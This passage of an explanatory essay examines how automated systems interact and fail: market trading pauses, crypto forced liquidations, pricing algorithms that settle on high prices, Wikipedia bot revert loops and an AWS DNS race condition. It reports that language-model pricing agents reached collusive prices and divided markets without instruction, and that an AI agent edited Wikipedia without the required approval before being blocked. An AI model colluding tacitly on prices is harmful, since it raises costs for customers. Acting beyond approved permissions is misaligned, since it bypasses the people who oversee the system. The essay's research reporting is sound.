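Some bands were also centred on the wrong price. If a fund opened without a trade, the processor used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. With few serious orders in the book, this midpoint could be far from the fund's value. For example, if a fund was worth $45 but its only quotes were a bid at $20 and an offer at $50, the midpoint was $35. Even the double-width band then ran only from $31.50 to $38.50, so the fund could not trade at its real value.

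After a pause, the fund's listing exchange held an auction to set a new price, but limits on the auction price could leave many sell orders unfilled. Trading then restarted with the same imbalance and often stopped again. On NYSE Arca, which listed most of these products, 79 securities paused at least five times each.

The rule also allowed some trades outside the band, which it was meant to prevent, because trading could restart a few milliseconds before the processor sent out the new band. Exchanges made 4,059 such trades, and in some cases the price dropped sharply and the security immediately paused again.

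The market-wide halt never took effect, even though SPY fell by more than 7%. This halt depends on the S&P 500 index, which the index provider generally calculates from each share's last price on the exchange where it is listed. Delayed openings on the NYSE, themselves a safeguard, meant that shares that hadn't yet opened still counted at Friday's closing price. The published index therefore fell only 5.2%, while the current value of the shares in SPY fell 8%. A 15-minute halt might not have helped, as SPY recovered within minutes, but nobody had decided against a halt for that reason.

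### What changed afterwards

The exchanges and the SEC changed how securities pause and reopen. Since 2016, if a security opens without a trade, its first price band has been based on the previous day's closing price. The number of pauses dropped significantly after this change.

A second set of changes, in effect since November 2017, dealt with repeated pauses. Previously, other venues could restart trading ten minutes after a pause began, even if the listing exchange had not reopened the security. According to an order in the Federal Register, they must now wait for the listing exchange to reopen it, unless that exchange has a technical failure, and no venue can restart trading without a price band. If too many buy or sell orders are left unmatched, the listing exchange extends the auction and gradually widens the range of possible prices. This makes the new price more reliable, but every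 venue now depends on one exchange to restart trading.

ICI had called for this kind of coordination soon after the crash, in *Traders, Start Your Engines*. It represents fund companies, which naturally preferred to blame the trading rules rather than their funds, but the repeated pauses support its argument.

In 2019 the SEC abolished the double-width bands at the opening, so the bands no longer narrow at 9:45. Past data suggested that this change could raise the number of ordinary shares entering a limit state in the first 15 minutes from 1.3 a day to 5.5, although the exchanges expected traders to adapt their quotes. The NYSE had already stopped accepting stop-loss orders in February 2016, but brokers can still hold such orders themselves and send the resulting market orders to the exchange, so the change did not end stop-loss selling.

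### Do pauses calm a market?

The five-second pause in Chicago during the Flash Crash is the best-known success, but it is only one case. Several studies have examined Limit Up-Limit Down. One, by SEC economists, found that it reduced extreme, short-lived price swings compared with the earlier pauses, though the result depended on the method. The exchanges' own assessment found fewer days on which a share had six or more cancelled trades. This is weaker evidence that the rule calmed trading, because a rule that forbids trades at extreme prices will reduce cancellations even if traders are just as frightened.

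Another SEC study found that pauses and cancelled trades had become more frequent in less heavily traded securities. The SEC replied that this study covered the period before the 2016 correction, so badly placed bands could explain the result. When the SEC made the rule permanent, the exchanges had not yet published an analysis of the 2017 changes, and the market had not had another morning like 24 August to test them.

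The prospect of a pause can also speed up a fall. If investors expect trading to stop at a certain price, those who need to sell have a reason to do so before the price gets there. Their sales push the price closer to that level, which gives others the same reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing model a market with a halt and find that prices become more volatile as they approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. In their model, a halt can help or harm, depending on whether people are trading to share risk or to speculate.

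On 4 January 2016, a rule took effect in China that paused the stock market for 15 minutes if the main index fell by 5% and closed it for the rest of the day if the fall reached 7%. The index reached both thresholds that day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Both times, the decline grew from 5% to 7% within minutes after the pause. The authorities suspended the rule after four days.

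We can't separate the effect of the rule from that of the news with only two bad days, but the design gave sellers an obvious reason to hurry. The thresholds were close together, and anyone who didn't sell in the short time between them might have to wait until the next day. The Chicago pause gave sellers much less reason to worry because it lasted only five seconds. A pause seems most likely to help when it is short, when traders know how it will end, and when the reopening brings buyers and sellers together. On 24 August 2015 each pause was short, but traders couldn't tell how many more would follow.

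### Forced sales on crypto exchanges

Ten years later, a different safeguard, automatic liquidation, contributed to a crash in cryptocurrencies. On 10 October 2025, prices fell sharply after President Trump threatened new tariffs on Chinese goods, and exchanges automatically closed customers' positions widely reported to total about $19 billion. Most of that was borrowed exposure, so traders lost much less than $19 billion of their own money.

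Most of these positions were in perpetual futures, which follow the price of an asset such as Bitcoin but never expire. A trader deposits only a fraction of a position's value, called margin. Some exchanges let traders hold positions worth up to 125 times their deposit, while about 10 to 15 times is usual for index futures in Chicago. At 125 times, a price move of 0.8% against the trader wipes out the deposit.

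*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who deposits $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position that gains if the price rises. A 10% fall would use up the whole deposit, so the exchange closes the position after a fall of about 9%, which is called forced liquidation. If the exchange can sell before the fall reaches 10%, the deposit covers the loss and any remainder can go into an insurance fund.

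For a single account, automatic liquidation is a sensible hard limit, since it stops a trader from losing money that belongs to other customers. But closing the position means selling, which can push the price down to the level at which the exchange liquidates the next account. The result resembles a stop-loss cascade, except that the traders didn't choose to place the orders and usually can't cancel them.

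A simple model with invented numbers shows how much this loop depends on liquidity. Suppose each 1% fall in the price forces $50 million of sales. The loop gain is that $50 million divided by the sales needed to lower the price by 1%. The total fall is the initial fall divided by one minus the gain. The table assumes that bad news causes an initial fall of 4%.

| Sales that lower the price by 1% | Loop gain | Total fall |
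|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 0.25 | 5.3% |
| $100 million | 0.50 | 8% |
| $60 million | 0.83 | 24% |
| $40 million | 1.25 | Continues until buyers return or the exchange runs out of accounts to close |

The liquidation rule and the customers' positions are the same in every row. If market makers withdraw, as they did on 24 August 2015, a limit that was safe the day before can start a runaway fall.

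### Closing the winners' positions

When prices fall too quickly, the loss on a position exceeds the deposit before the exchange can sell. In Chitra's example, if the exchange can sell the $10,000 position only after a 12% fall, the loss is $1,200 and the deposit covers $1,000. The insurance fund pays the remaining $200. If many accounts fail at once and the fund runs out, the exchange closes profitable positions to cover the losses, which is called auto-deleveraging.

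Suppose another trader had bet the same amount on a fall and was $1,200 ahead. The exchange could close the two positions against each other at the price where the loser's deposit ran out. The winner would get $1,000 instead of $1,200. Neither position passes through the order book, so closing them this way doesn't push the price down further and can interrupt the cascade.

Closing winning bets automatically can also cause trouble on other exchanges. A market maker might hold $10,000 of Bitcoin on one exchange and an equal bet against it on another, so that gains on one offset losses on the other. If the second exchange closes the winning bet, the market maker is left holding unprotected Bitcoin in a falling market. Its program may then sell the Bitcoin or stop quoting prices, and either would reduce liquidity. The second exchange sees only the account on its own books, where the bet looks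 like pure profit.

Most exchanges rank winning traders by their profit multiplied by their leverage, the ratio of position to deposit, and close the highest-ranked traders' positions first. Well over 95% of trading in perpetual futures takes place on exchanges that use this ranking. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) instead treats the choice of positions as a way to minimise the exchange's remaining risk. Chitra proves that, in his model, no method can fully satisfy the goals of solvency, revenue for the exchange and fairness to traders at once.

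On 10 October several exchanges, including Binance and Hyperliquid, used auto-deleveraging. Hyperliquid closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. Chitra estimates that about $650 million of this, almost a third, exceeded what the exchange needed to cover its losses, and that the excess cost winning traders between $45 million and $51.7 million. He calculated these figures afterwards, with complete data and his own benchmark, whereas the exchange had to act while prices were still moving.

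Chitra's comparison also suggests that Binance overused auto-deleveraging far more than Hyperliquid did. Yet by the end of November, the total size of open positions had recovered on Binance but was still down by nearly half on Hyperliquid. Some commentators blame Hyperliquid's lasting decline on its aggressive use of auto-deleveraging, which can't be the whole explanation if Chitra is right about Binance.

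### One token with two prices

Traders can also use other crypto tokens as their deposit, which the exchange then has to value. One such token was USDe, which is designed to stay close to one dollar. On 10 October it fell to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed much closer to a dollar on other exchanges. Binance valued customers' USDe using prices from its own market.

Suppose a trader deposited 10,000 USDe and needed at least $7,000 of margin. At 65 cents per USDe, the deposit was worth $6,500, so the exchange would close the trader's position even if it had not lost any money. If the exchange also sold the USDe, it would lower the price it was using to value every other customer's USDe. Arbitrage would normally close the price gap between exchanges, but traders need money on the right exchange and a quick way to move the tokens.

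Binance compensated affected users and changed how it calculated the token's price, in part by factoring in what holders could redeem it for. Using the redemption value resembles the cost-based term that would have stopped the booksellers' spiral, because both tie the price to something outside the feedback loop.

People still disagree about how much the gap contributed to the crash. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), a comparison of seven crypto crashes, classes this one as a "collateral-depeg cascade", meaning that a token used as a deposit lost its fixed value. But according to Binance, the wider market reached its low about 15 minutes before the gap in USDe was widest. If those times are right, the gap can't have caused the market's low, although it could have forced the sale of many positions afterwards. It might also have had a smaller effect before USDe reached its own lowest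 price.

The order of individual liquidations would help to settle this, but not every exchange makes its records public. Hyperliquid runs its liquidations and auto-deleveraging on a publicly readable system, as *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) points out, so outsiders can reconstruct what it did. Binance no longer publishes files of individual liquidations for any date, so *Where does the criticality live?* had to infer the forced sales there from their effects, such as the fall in the number of open positions. With the full record, researchers could check whether accounts holding USDe failed before the market reached its low or only afterwards.

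## Pricing algorithms that settle on high prices

Pricing programs can also settle on prices that look normal but are higher than they would be under competition. These are harder to notice than a $23.7 million book, which is so obviously mispriced that somebody soon looks into it. The programs' owners may not have planned the high prices, but they have little reason to stop them because they earn more at their customers' expense.

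An invented market shows why lasting high prices need an explanation. Two shops sell similar goods, which cost them nothing to supply. Each shop's daily sales are 60, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price.

| Shop A's price | Shop B's price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 | $800 | $800 |
| $30 | $30 | $900 | $900 |
| $22.50 | $30 | $1,012.50 | $675 |

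When both shops charge $20, neither can earn more by changing only its own price, and economists treat this as the competitive level. Both would earn more if they both charged $30, the price a cartel would choose. But one shop could then earn still more by cutting its price to $22.50, which would give the other a reason to cut its price too. Prices should fall back to $20 unless something discourages the first cut.

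In a cartel, the threat of a price war keeps members from undercutting each other. Many economists use the word "collusion" only for high prices maintained by such a system of rewards and punishments. Competition authorities, however, usually act only against explicit agreements. Programs that learned to punish each other's price cuts without communicating would be colluding in the economists' sense, but their owners might not be breaking the law.

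### Two programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would discover such a system on their own. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can face and a column for every price it can charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the future profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the program updates only the cell it has just used:

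new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ, which is below one, makes later profits count for less. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the old estimate is $100. If the program has just earned $6 and its highest estimate for its new situation is $104, the new estimate is $100.72. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks one at random, because otherwise it would learn nothing about the alternatives.

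In the simulated market, two firms sell similar products and set their prices at the same time. Each program can choose from 15 prices and remembers only the last price each firm charged. That gives 225 possible situations and a table of 3,375 cells, one for each price in each situation. If a unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the cartel price about 1.92. The programs start by choosing at random and experiment less over time. They don't communicate, and nobody has instructed them to collude.

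Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means full competition, and 100% means a perfect cartel. In the two shops' market, for example, a daily profit of $885 each would be a gain of 85%. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the setting the researchers examined most closely, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four. When one firm kept entering and leaving the market at random, the gain dropped below 60%.

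### A forced price cut

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers let the programs settle, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. In many sessions, both programs had settled at 1.78. Under the model's demand formula, cutting to 1.62 raises the price-cutting program's profit in that period by about 10%.

In the next period, the other program cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. The program that had cut first, now setting its own price again, also charged a low price. Both then raised their prices gradually, usually returning to their original levels within five to seven periods. Overall, the first cut reduced that program's discounted future profit by 3–4%, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

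Two further results suggest that this was a punishment. After a small forced price cut, both programs set even lower prices before raising them again, which would be odd if prices were just gradually returning to a stable level. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, so they could not punish price cuts, profits were only slightly above the competitive level.

These pricing algorithms damp price changes, whereas the booksellers' fixed rules amplified them. In 92% of sessions, prices returned to their usual level from any starting point. Because the market is stable, a safeguard that looks for runaway prices would never take effect. A price ceiling would help only if somebody already knew the competitive price.

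### Would anyone wait that long?

In a typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle. That would take more than three years at 30 price updates an hour, the most Amazon's interface allowed, according to *Algorithmic Collusion*, a study of faster learning methods. Few sellers would let an experimental program learn for that long.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel go further in *Artificial Collusion* (*Management Science*), objecting that the simulations commit both competitors to the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, starting at the same moment. A firm has no obvious reason to accept this, because the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried did better than Q-learning. They argue that rivals would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to coordinate their software so closely, and that authorities have no reason yet to be especially suspicious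 of pricing algorithms.

Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that their programs took a long time to settle, and offered two partial answers. Profits began to rise long before the programs had settled, although only modestly at first. Firms could also train their programs in a simulation before using them. To test this second answer, the researchers matched programs that had already settled with new rivals. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned applied only to its old rival. But the new pairs settled again in less than a tenth of the original time and recovered most of the lost profit.

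The objection about identical programs is harder to answer. Calvano and colleagues tried firms with unequal costs and programs with different learning settings, and prices stayed high, but they left competition between different kinds of algorithm to later research. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also points out there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. The simulation is therefore good evidence that independent programs can reach high prices, but weak evidence that sellers' current software does.

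### Strategy or mistake?

A second dispute is about what the programs have learned. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes genuine collusion, in which punishment keeps prices high, from spurious collusion, in which the programs fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable.

Q-learning can easily make this mistake because it updates only the cells it uses. Suppose shop A's program tried $22.50 a few times, but its rival was experimenting with low prices on those days. The trials earned little, so the program's estimate for $22.50 is too low. Once the random experiments end, the program always charges $30 and never corrects the error. *Learning to Charge More* proves that Q-learning programs can lock themselves into high prices in this way when experimentation stops, though some of the patterns it analyses involve punishment.

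Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, simulated programs that operate batteries in an electricity market. They found that apparent collusion could come from too little exploration rather than from clever strategy. With Tchakarov, they later showed in *Collusion by mistake* that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones, which suggests that better software could bring prices down.

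Calvano and colleagues had checked for such mistakes by calculating the best possible reply to each program's settled strategy. In their main setting, both programs were already using that reply in about half the sessions, and on average they gave up only 0.2% of their profit. By this measure, a cleverer rival would gain very little.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment and found the same high prices and the same reaction to a forced cut. But when they switched off learning and examined the programs' fixed strategies, they concluded that the punishment deterred only a price cut that no profit-maximising program would choose. On their account, high prices last because the programs never try the cuts that would be profitable. This contradicts the earlier finding that price cuts are almost never profitable, and nobody has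 yet reconciled the two. Both studies found that prices end up high, so the dispute matters less to customers than to anyone predicting how long high prices would last if a better program arrived.

A simpler mistake, which doesn't involve Q-learning, is to ignore competitors when estimating demand. Calvano and colleagues cite earlier work on revenue management systems that did this, such as those that set air fares. Suppose both shops raise their prices from $20 to $21 on the same day, and each shop's sales fall from 40 to 39. A program that ignores its rival will estimate that it loses one sale by charging a dollar more, although it would have lost two if it had raised its price alone. If the shops' prices always move together, the program will estimate its sales as 60 minus its price. The most profitable price on that estimate is $30, which is what a cartel would charge.

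The error comes from correlated price changes. If the two shops changed their prices at unrelated times, each program would measure its own demand correctly. Neither program uses the other's price, and no punishment is involved.

### A difference in speed is enough

Prices can rise even without learning, punishment or mistakes. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) found from detailed price data that some online retailers change prices more often than others and respond automatically to their rivals. They then modelled competition between sellers that update their prices at different speeds.

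In the two shops' market, suppose shop A sets its price each morning and shop B has a program that responds at once by setting B's most profitable price given A's, which is $15 plus a quarter of A's price. If A cuts its price by $1, the program cuts B's by 25 cents, and A gains 1.75 sales instead of the two it would gain if B's price stayed the same. A therefore gains fewer sales by cutting its price and loses fewer by raising it.

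A now earns the most by charging $21.43, and B's program responds by charging $20.36. Both prices are above the competitive price of $20. A earns about $804 a day and B about $829, up from $800 each. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (2022) explains that the faster firm takes customers from the slower one while both charge more than the competitive price. The slower firm has nothing to gain by starting a price war, because its rival can always win it.

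The objections to Q-learning don't apply to this result, because it doesn't depend on training or on the sellers using the same software. It does assume that the slower seller understands how its rival will respond, so it is a less clear case of an outcome that nobody foresaw. The price rise in this example is also far smaller than a cartel could achieve, though its size in a real market would depend on the customers.

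### German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is scarce because firms rarely disclose what software they use. German petrol stations offer better price data than most, because they have had to report every price change in real time since 2013. According to trade publications, machine-learning pricing software became widely available to them in 2017.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the price records to infer which stations had adopted it. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, describe the method in an article with the same title. They looked for a sudden change in any of four habits:

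- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors
- how strongly it reacted to changes in the price of crude oil
- how strongly it reacted to local weather

A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. A new manager, for example, might both install the software and raise prices. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how many of its brand's stations had adopted. They assumed that head offices help pay for the software but don't respond to any one station's circumstances. They estimated that adoption raised margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15%.

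Margins did not rise significantly at stations with no local competitor. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the pricing software, and then by almost 40%. If the software had only predicted demand better, margins should have risen at stations without competitors too.

An earlier draft by Assad and colleagues (2021) reports that the increase began about a year after both stations in an area had adopted the software. That fits programs that learn slowly, but it could also reflect owners gradually trusting the software with more decisions. Where both stations had adopted it, each was more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. Quick responses were one of the signs used to identify adopters, so some of this pattern results from the method, but that doesn't explain why stations responded faster only to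 price cuts.

These findings fit Brown and MacKay's explanation less well. By their account, a difference in speed should raise prices when only one of two stations in an area has the software, but the draft found no change in those areas. Perhaps the other stations could already respond fast enough by hand.

The study can't show whether competing stations had bought the same software. Harrington (2024) notes that German stations widely adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If neighbouring stations were using the same product, some of the increase might have come from sharing a supplier rather than from separate programs adapting to each other. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to survey stations about the software they use, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

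### Pricing by language models

Large language models could remove the main practical obstacle to the Q-learning result. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that Q-learning programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. A language model needs no market-specific training, and its owner can instruct it in plain English.

The economists Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer were among the first to test such agents in a simulated market. They found that the agents could reach prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. This weakens the objection about time, since an agent that is competent from the start doesn't need three years of trial and error. The result doesn't show whether the agents are punishing each other or have just picked a high price and kept it.

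Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing up the market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models ran firms that chose how much of several products to make. Firms that could remember earlier rounds came to specialise in different products, even when they could not communicate. A test for matching prices alone might miss this.

Most experiments have used identical or nearly identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that real sellers would use different models, private instructions and different information, and would update their prices at different intervals. Any of these differences could disrupt coordination. But many sellers might rent the same few models, which could make their prices move together, as can happen with trading agents. Experiments with two copies of one model are therefore a reasonable guide only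 to markets where every seller uses the same supplier.

### RealPage and the shared vendor

RealPage, a US company whose software recommends rents to landlords, often comes up in the same discussions, but its case is different. Landlords gave the company data such as their rents and how many of their flats were occupied. Renters and the US Justice Department alleged that the software used competing landlords' confidential data to recommend higher rents. North Carolina's attorney general claimed that landlords used it for about a third of one- and two-bedroom flats in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

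These landlords were competitors, but their prices came from one vendor's system, so their pricing algorithms were not independently deployed. Lawyers call such an arrangement "hub-and-spoke", with the vendor as the hub. Carissimo (2025) notes that a third party with full control could direct pricing algorithms to learn the most collusive strategies, while it remains an open question how easily they would collude without one.

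In May 2026 a federal judge in North Carolina approved a settlement between RealPage and the Justice Department (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' non-public data to help landlords set rents, but did not have to admit wrongdoing. North Carolina's own case remained active. One group that favours stricter enforcement criticised the settlement, but the government told the court that the settlement fully resolved the problem (Perlman, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, 2026).

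On 15 October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to separate settlements in which 41 landlords and property managers will pay renters $359.9 million. The companies deny breaking the law. According to Realtid's Swedish report, *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, the settlements don't cover RealPage and the renters' case against it continues. The headline in the trade publication Multifamily Dive, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026), suggests that the case is over, although the article quotes a legal expert who doubted that this was the final word on algorithmic pricing. The settlements don't establish how much RealPage's software raised rents, if at all.

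The RealPage settlement could target the confidential data that linked competitors. Calvano and colleagues' two programs had no such link, because each used only its own profits and public prices. The researchers suggest that authorities could instead obtain suspect programs and test them in a simulated market. Authorities would need to test the same programs that had competed with each other, with everything they had learned, because a program paired with a new rival may look competitive at first.

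Clark and Ershov suggest testing programs before firms use them and flagging any that punish price cuts in order to keep prices high. Such a test would not catch two programs that ignore each other and misjudge demand, or a fast program that only ever chooses its most profitable price. Even if a test found a problem, authorities might not be able to act on it. Clark and Ershov explain that in most countries, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own initiative doesn't break current competition law.

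## Outside markets: Wikipedia's editing bots and Amazon's DNS automation

The earlier cases all involved money, and usually competitors, but Wikipedia's editing bots involve neither. They are programs that volunteers write to do repetitive jobs on the online encyclopedia, such as checking spelling, removing vandalism and repairing links. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor*, the researcher Taha Yasseri points out that the bots don't compete and all share the goal of improving the encyclopedia. Even so, a study he co-wrote found that they often undid each other's work.

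### Counting reverts

In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues measured disagreement by counting reverts, which undo an edit by restoring an earlier version of the page. They calculated a digital fingerprint of an article's full text after every edit and looked for fingerprints that recurred. If the text went from version A to version B and back to A, the last editor had reverted the one before.

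They did this for 13 language editions over roughly Wikipedia's first ten years, 2001 to 2010. They started with 6,627 accounts that looked like bots, and after checking them kept 1,549, each linked to a human owner. On English Wikipedia, they found these differences between bots and people:

| English Wikipedia | Bots reverting bots | People reverting people |
|---|---|---|
| Average reverts per editor | 105 | 3 |
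| Reverts as a share of edits | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| Pairs in which each had reverted the other | 46% | 9% |

The third row is better evidence of conflict than the first, which attracts the most attention. Bots make far more edits than people do, and per edit, people reverted each other about 40 times as often. The third row suggests that bots often responded to a revert with one of their own. These responses typically came about a month later, partly because many bots work through the articles in turn.

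Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots designed to collaborate could disagree continuously, sometimes for years. They thought this was probably because people created bots individually and had no formal way to coordinate with other owners.

### Most of the reverts were upkeep

The study appeared in a journal in 2017 and received wide press coverage. Later that year, Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, examined what the bots had been doing. They collected 561,936 cases, from seven language editions up to the end of 2016, in which one bot had reverted another in an article. Half of these reverts came more than two months after the original edit. In 93.9% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted back on that article.

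One of their examples is the article on relations between Japan and the United States. An old title, spelled with a hyphen, redirected readers to the article, whose title had a dash. In February 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash. The old title then led only to another redirect, so a bot called Xqbot pointed it straight to the article. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and a second bot, DarknessBot, updated the old redirect to match. This restored the redirect's earlier text exactly, so it counted as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot. But both bots were running the same code for the same purpose, and any disagreement was between the human editors.

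Repairing redirects and links between language editions accounted for 95.8% of the reverts. In March 2013, for example, a bot called Addbot removed over 146,000 links that other bots had added. A central database had made the links redundant, and Wikipedia's editors had approved their removal.

Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reverts using the short summaries that bots attach to their edits, and checked random samples by hand. They estimated that at most 4% were real conflicts. The figure fell to about 0.5% when they left out routine work and counted only reverts within 180 days, by pairs of bots that had reverted each other more than once on the same page.

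The two studies seem to disagree about how often bots reverted each other because they counted different things. Tsvetkova and colleagues counted a pair as reciprocal if each bot had reverted the other anywhere on Wikipedia. Two link-repairing bots that each worked on thousands of articles could easily do that without contesting the same article. Geiger and Halfaker looked at each article separately, which is a better test for a feedback loop.

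Their count has weaknesses too. An edit summary shows what a programmer intended, which may not be what the bot did. In the stricter count, 1,722 of the 1,732 reverts they identified as bot fights were on English Wikipedia, the edition they knew best, so they may have missed conflicts elsewhere. Halfaker also worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia. But their main conclusion is convincing, and the earlier study partly supports it. Tsvetkova and colleagues found that most of the disagreement involved links between language editions, and believed this disagreement had ended once the central database took over those links.

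### Three real loops

Bots with a common goal can undo each other's work for a long time before anyone notices, so a narrower version of the original claim holds. In the clearest case, Mathbot maintained lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics, and wrote each link in a long form that gave the page's name twice. FrescoBot, which tidied links, removed the repetition, and Mathbot put it back at its next daily update. This went on from April 2010 to October 2012, with 41 reverts.

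Both bots worked as designed, but they kept undoing each other's edits, and switching off either one would have stopped the loop. The loop neither grew nor died out. It repeated about once every six weeks, which matches FrescoBot's schedule of running every month or two. The harm was tiny because readers saw the same link either way.

A shorter conflict began in 2009, when editors decided to rename the category for Super Nintendo games. An administrator told Cydebot to move the articles to the new category but forgot to update a page that another bot, RussBot, used as its guide. RussBot moved the articles back, and Cydebot moved them again. Both bots followed their instructions correctly, but the instructions contradicted each other. RussBot's developer noticed, corrected the page and warned Cydebot's developer.

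The fastest loop began in July 2016 with a bug in CyberBot II. The bot was supposed to add archived copies to references whose links no longer worked, but it deleted part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, and CyberBot II then broke the same reference again. The two bots made 396 reverts on 15 pages, including 41 on one page in four days. CyberBot II had malfunctioned, as Knight's router had, but the edits repeated only because AnomieBOT kept repairing the references. CyberBot II's edit summaries still described each deletion as a rescued source, so a person checking only the summaries would have found nothing wrong.

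### How Wikipedia approves and stops bots

English Wikipedia's bot policy requires owners to get approval for each task from the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of experienced users. The owner describes the task, other editors can comment, and the group usually allows a short supervised trial. The owner must repair any damage the bot causes, and by convention a bot makes no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval. The policy also suggests an off switch, such as a page the bot checks before it edits, so that people other than the owner can stop it.

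A trial on the live site can reveal conflicts that a test of the bot alone would miss, but only if they appear quickly. Each cycle of the loop between Mathbot and FrescoBot took about six weeks, so a short trial would probably have missed it. Wikipedia therefore also depends on people noticing problems later. Any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its approved task, and other editors can restore earlier versions of the pages. Geiger and Halfaker found no conflict that Wikipedians hadn't already identified and resolved.

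Administrators can also block an unapproved bot without showing that it has done harm. In March 2026 they blocked TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that researched and wrote articles. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identifies its operator as Bryan Jacobs, a technology executive. A post on the agent's blog, quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook*, described the edits as accurate but the block as fair, because the agent had not applied for approval.

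### How Amazon's automation deleted a live record

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing services to other companies, had a much more damaging failure on 19 and 20 October 2025, US Pacific time. According to the company's own account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the failure began in its Northern Virginia region in DynamoDB, a database service that many customers and other AWS services use.

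A program that connects to DynamoDB first looks up DynamoDB's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns the numerical addresses of machines. In this case the machines were load balancers, which spread requests across many servers. DynamoDB and similar services need hundreds of thousands of DNS records, too many for people to keep up to date by hand.

AWS had divided this job between two programs. The planner monitored the load balancers and regularly produced a new plan listing which ones to use and how much traffic each should get. Three copies of the second program, the enactor, applied the plans. The copies ran independently in separate groups of data centres, so that updates could continue if one failed.

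Before applying a plan, an enactor checked once that it was newer than the last plan applied. It then updated the service's addresses one at a time, retrying if another enactor was updating the same address. When it had finished, it deleted plans much older than its own. On 19 October one enactor was unusually slow. The table shows what followed, with invented plan numbers:

| What happened | Why the program's rule allowed it | Plan in use at DynamoDB's main address |
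|---|---|---|
| The slow enactor started work on plan 100 | Plan 100 was newer than plan 99 | 99 |
| The planner produced plans 101 to 110 | Its job was to keep producing plans | 99 |
| A fast enactor applied plan 110 everywhere | Plan 110 was newer than plan 99 | 110 |
| The slow enactor reached the main address and applied plan 100 | It had already passed its only check | 100 |
| The fast enactor deleted plan 100 | Plan 100 was much older than plan 110 | None |

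The slow enactor's check was correct when it was made but out of date by the time the enactor used the result. The fast enactor correctly identified plan 100 as old, but its rule didn't check whether the plan was in use, which an old plan normally wouldn't be. Deleting it removed every address from DynamoDB's main record, so programs could no longer make new connections through that record.

The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any of the three enactors from applying later plans, so engineers had to repair it by hand. The record disappeared at 11:48 pm. Engineers had traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 am and had restored all the DNS information by 2:25 am.

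### Race conditions

Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, which means that the outcome depends on the order in which programs act. Three steps mattered here, and only one of these orders empties the record:

- If the slow enactor applies plan 100 before the fast one applies plan 110, the newer plan replaces the older one.
- If the fast enactor applies plan 110 and deletes plan 100 before the slow one gets to it, there is no old plan left to apply.
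- If the slow enactor applies plan 100 between those two steps, the clean-up deletes the plan in use.

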